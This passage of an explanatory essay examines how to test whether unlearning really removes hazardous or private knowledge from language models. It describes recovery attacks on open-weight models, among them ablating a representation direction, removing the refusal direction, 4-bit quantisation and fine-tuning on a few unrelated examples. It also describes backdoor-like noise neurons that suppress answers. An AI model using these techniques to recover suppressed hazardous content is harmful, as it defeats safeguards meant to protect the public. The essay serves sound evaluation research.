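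"Most" means more than half, which is well above the 25 per cent that random ranking would give, but random ranking is too low a baseline here. Some of the questions that the original model got right can be answered from general knowledge or by eliminating implausible options, so even a model that had never trained on hacking material would score above 25 per cent on them. Running the same check on such a model would show how far above. The evaluator also has to allow for differences in length between the options.

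If the model ranks the correct text highly and the reference model scores much lower, the result refutes the claim that the content is gone from the weights. It only casts doubt on the claim that no prompt can make the model produce the content, because picking the right text from four options is easier than writing it without seeing it first. Infobae notes that the study did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

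### Evidence from inside the model

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the mechanism. Each neuron in these models activates on some pattern in the text and adds a vector to the model's internal representation. The vector's direction is fixed, and its length increases with the strength of the activation. Comparing each neuron before and after unlearning showed them which ones had changed and on what kind of text.

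The methods with the best results on the standard test worked like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. According to Infobae, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text and stayed weakly active on other text. The output of these neurons added noise that disrupted the computation of the answer.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to resist retraining) followed the other pattern, in which the model appeared to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that these methods also strengthened neurons that were already active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most methods and by a factor of hundreds for TAR. This would explain why they also damaged the model's performance on unrelated subjects.

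Editing the model gives stronger evidence than observing it. In several of the models, which had about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. However, the restored neurons came from the original model and might have reintroduced some of the missing content. The random control does not rule this out, because the random neurons may have had nothing to do with the subject.

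A second edit avoids that problem. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal representations of cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction from models that had been through one of two unlearning methods, K-FADE or CUT. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent, as 凤凰网 reports. A direction is a single list of numbers, the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions. Most of the recovered answers must have been in the weights already.

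The same result shows that the answer-text check gives false negatives. Before the edit, these models ranked the correct text first less than half the time. If the percentages refer to the same set of questions, they would have been among the nine models that did not meet the criterion, even though they still held much of the content.

Removing a direction can also test whether a model is only refusing to answer. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, describes removing the direction associated with refusal and then measuring accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A rise in accuracy would mean that the model had been withholding answers it could give. If accuracy stayed low, another mechanism could still be hiding the answers, such as the noise that Shone and Dunlap found.

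These edits require access to the model's weights. They are realistic attacks on models whose weights are public, but they are weak evidence of what a customer could get from a hosted chatbot.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation is the simplest change to the weights, and many developers quantise models to save memory. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. Dorna and colleagues later used the same effect to test how robust metrics are.

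Rounding adds no information, so a birthplace that reappears afterward must have been in the unrounded model, unless it was a lucky guess. Rounding a retrained reference model in the same way shows how much of the rise could be due to luck or to a general change in how the model writes.

Another forum post, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, uses TOFU rather than MUSE for this test because a MUSE fact that reappears after compression might come from the model's first round of training, not from the forget set. The experiment includes a model trained only on the retain set as a control.

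If the score doesn't rise, the model may still contain the content, because rounding may not undo large changes to the weights. A rise also matters for the one-prompt and any-prompt claims if the developer plans to release the rounded model, because the original test results don't apply to it.

### Retraining on related or unrelated data

Relearning tests whether a little further training brings the content back. The new training data can be part of the forget set, public texts on the same subject, or unrelated texts. Someone who downloads a model is unlikely to have the forget set, so attacks that use the last two are more realistic.

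*Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows why relearning tests can detect what output tests miss. The researchers trained two "student" models to imitate the outputs of an "oracle", which served as the standard for perfect unlearning. One student started from a model trained on both the retain and forget data, and the other from random weights. After this training, the first student's token scores differed very little from the oracle's, but it relearned the targeted ability much faster than the oracle or the other student. Its weights therefore retained something that its outputs did not show.

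Relearning speed does not show which facts remain. A model could relearn quickly because it still knows the answers, or because it has kept useful concepts and vocabulary. Both may matter for a dangerous subject, but for a private address it only matters whether the model still knows the address.

The evidence is more direct when the new training data is unrelated to the subject. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was one of several ways to recover most of the supposedly unlearned abilities. Those ten examples can't teach a model cybersecurity or virology, so they must have undone the suppression.

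### Training on some facts and testing others

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that divides the facts the model should have lost into two groups. The attacker trains the unlearned model on the first group, then tests it on the second, which contains facts of the same kind that can't be guessed from the first. If accuracy on the second group rises, the training has made existing knowledge accessible again.

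In the Tamboro example, the attacker might train the model on the birthplaces of ten other invented authors and then ask for Tamboro's. Training on the fact that another author was born in Lyon doesn't teach the model that Tamboro was born in Porto. If the model now answers Porto, the training probably reversed a general tendency to withhold birthplaces.

Deeb and Roger recovered 88 per cent of the models' accuracy before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. A ratio like this needs adjusting for guesses. If a model scored 70 per cent on four-option questions before unlearning, random guessing would score 25 per cent, more than a third of the original accuracy. Recovering 88 per cent of the original accuracy would mean a score of about 62 per cent. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a recovery of about 81 per cent, which is still a large share.

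The method depends on how the evaluator divides the facts. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and some reveal the answers to others. One question asks how Nikolai Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity has influenced his work, and another asks how he identifies. Training on the first would supply the answer to the second. Keeping all questions about an author in the same group avoids this problem.

Hazardous knowledge is harder to divide into independent facts, because facts about one virus may help a model infer facts about another. The evaluator can look for specific details that don't follow from general principles, but a test of only these details could miss the understanding that makes the subject dangerous.

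### Whether the check puts the information back

Feng and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that some checks introduce a lot of new information to the model. If an evaluator trains a model on the forget set and the model then answers correctly, the training may have taught it the answers, and the unlearning could have worked perfectly before the test.

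A higher test score after further training on related text doesn't show that a model had kept the knowledge, because models that never had it can also improve. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered dangerous biology out of the texts used to train models from scratch, then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biorisk papers, from the same body of work as the WMDP questions. All the models improved on WMDP, including the filtered ones.

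The filtered models nevertheless remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. That comparison suggests a way to answer the objection, which is to run the same check on an unlearned model and on a model that lacked the content, then compare the results. Combining this with held-out facts makes the test stricter. Invented accuracies on four-option questions show how it would work:

| Model | Retrained facts, before (%) | Retrained facts, after (%) | Held-out facts, before (%) | Held-out facts, after (%) |
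|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model with hidden content | 27 | 95 | 27 | 62 |
| Unlearned model without the content | 27 | 95 | 27 | 34 |
| Retrained reference model | 26 | 95 | 26 | 33 |

All three models learn the facts they are given, so the first two columns can't be used to tell what unlearning removed. The reference model also improves by seven points on the held-out facts, perhaps because it has learned the style of the questions or which kinds of answer tend to be right. The model with hidden content finishes 29 points above the reference model, and the other finishes one point above it. With 200 held-out questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine points, so only the 29-point difference is evidence of remaining knowledge.

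A matched control has to lack the content. The LessWrong post on knowledge recovery compares retrained unlearned models with the ordinary Llama model after the same unrelated training. Because the ordinary model has the knowledge, this comparison helps identify general gains or damage from the training, but it doesn't show how much a model without the knowledge would improve.

The objection also applies to checks that don't change the weights. A multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer, a passage to complete may include clues, and a decoder trained on the forget set can learn the answers itself. Asking a reference model the same question, or applying the same decoder to it, shows how much of the content the check supplied. For the attacks on TOFU, the reference model would also need the same number of revised prompts and the same judge, because each extra prompt gives a model another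 chance to be right or to be wrongly judged right.

When no reference model exists, the best way to avoid teaching the model the answers during the test is to train it on unrelated data and test it on held-out facts. The evaluator still has to estimate how often the model guesses correctly, for instance by testing an older or filtered model of similar general ability.
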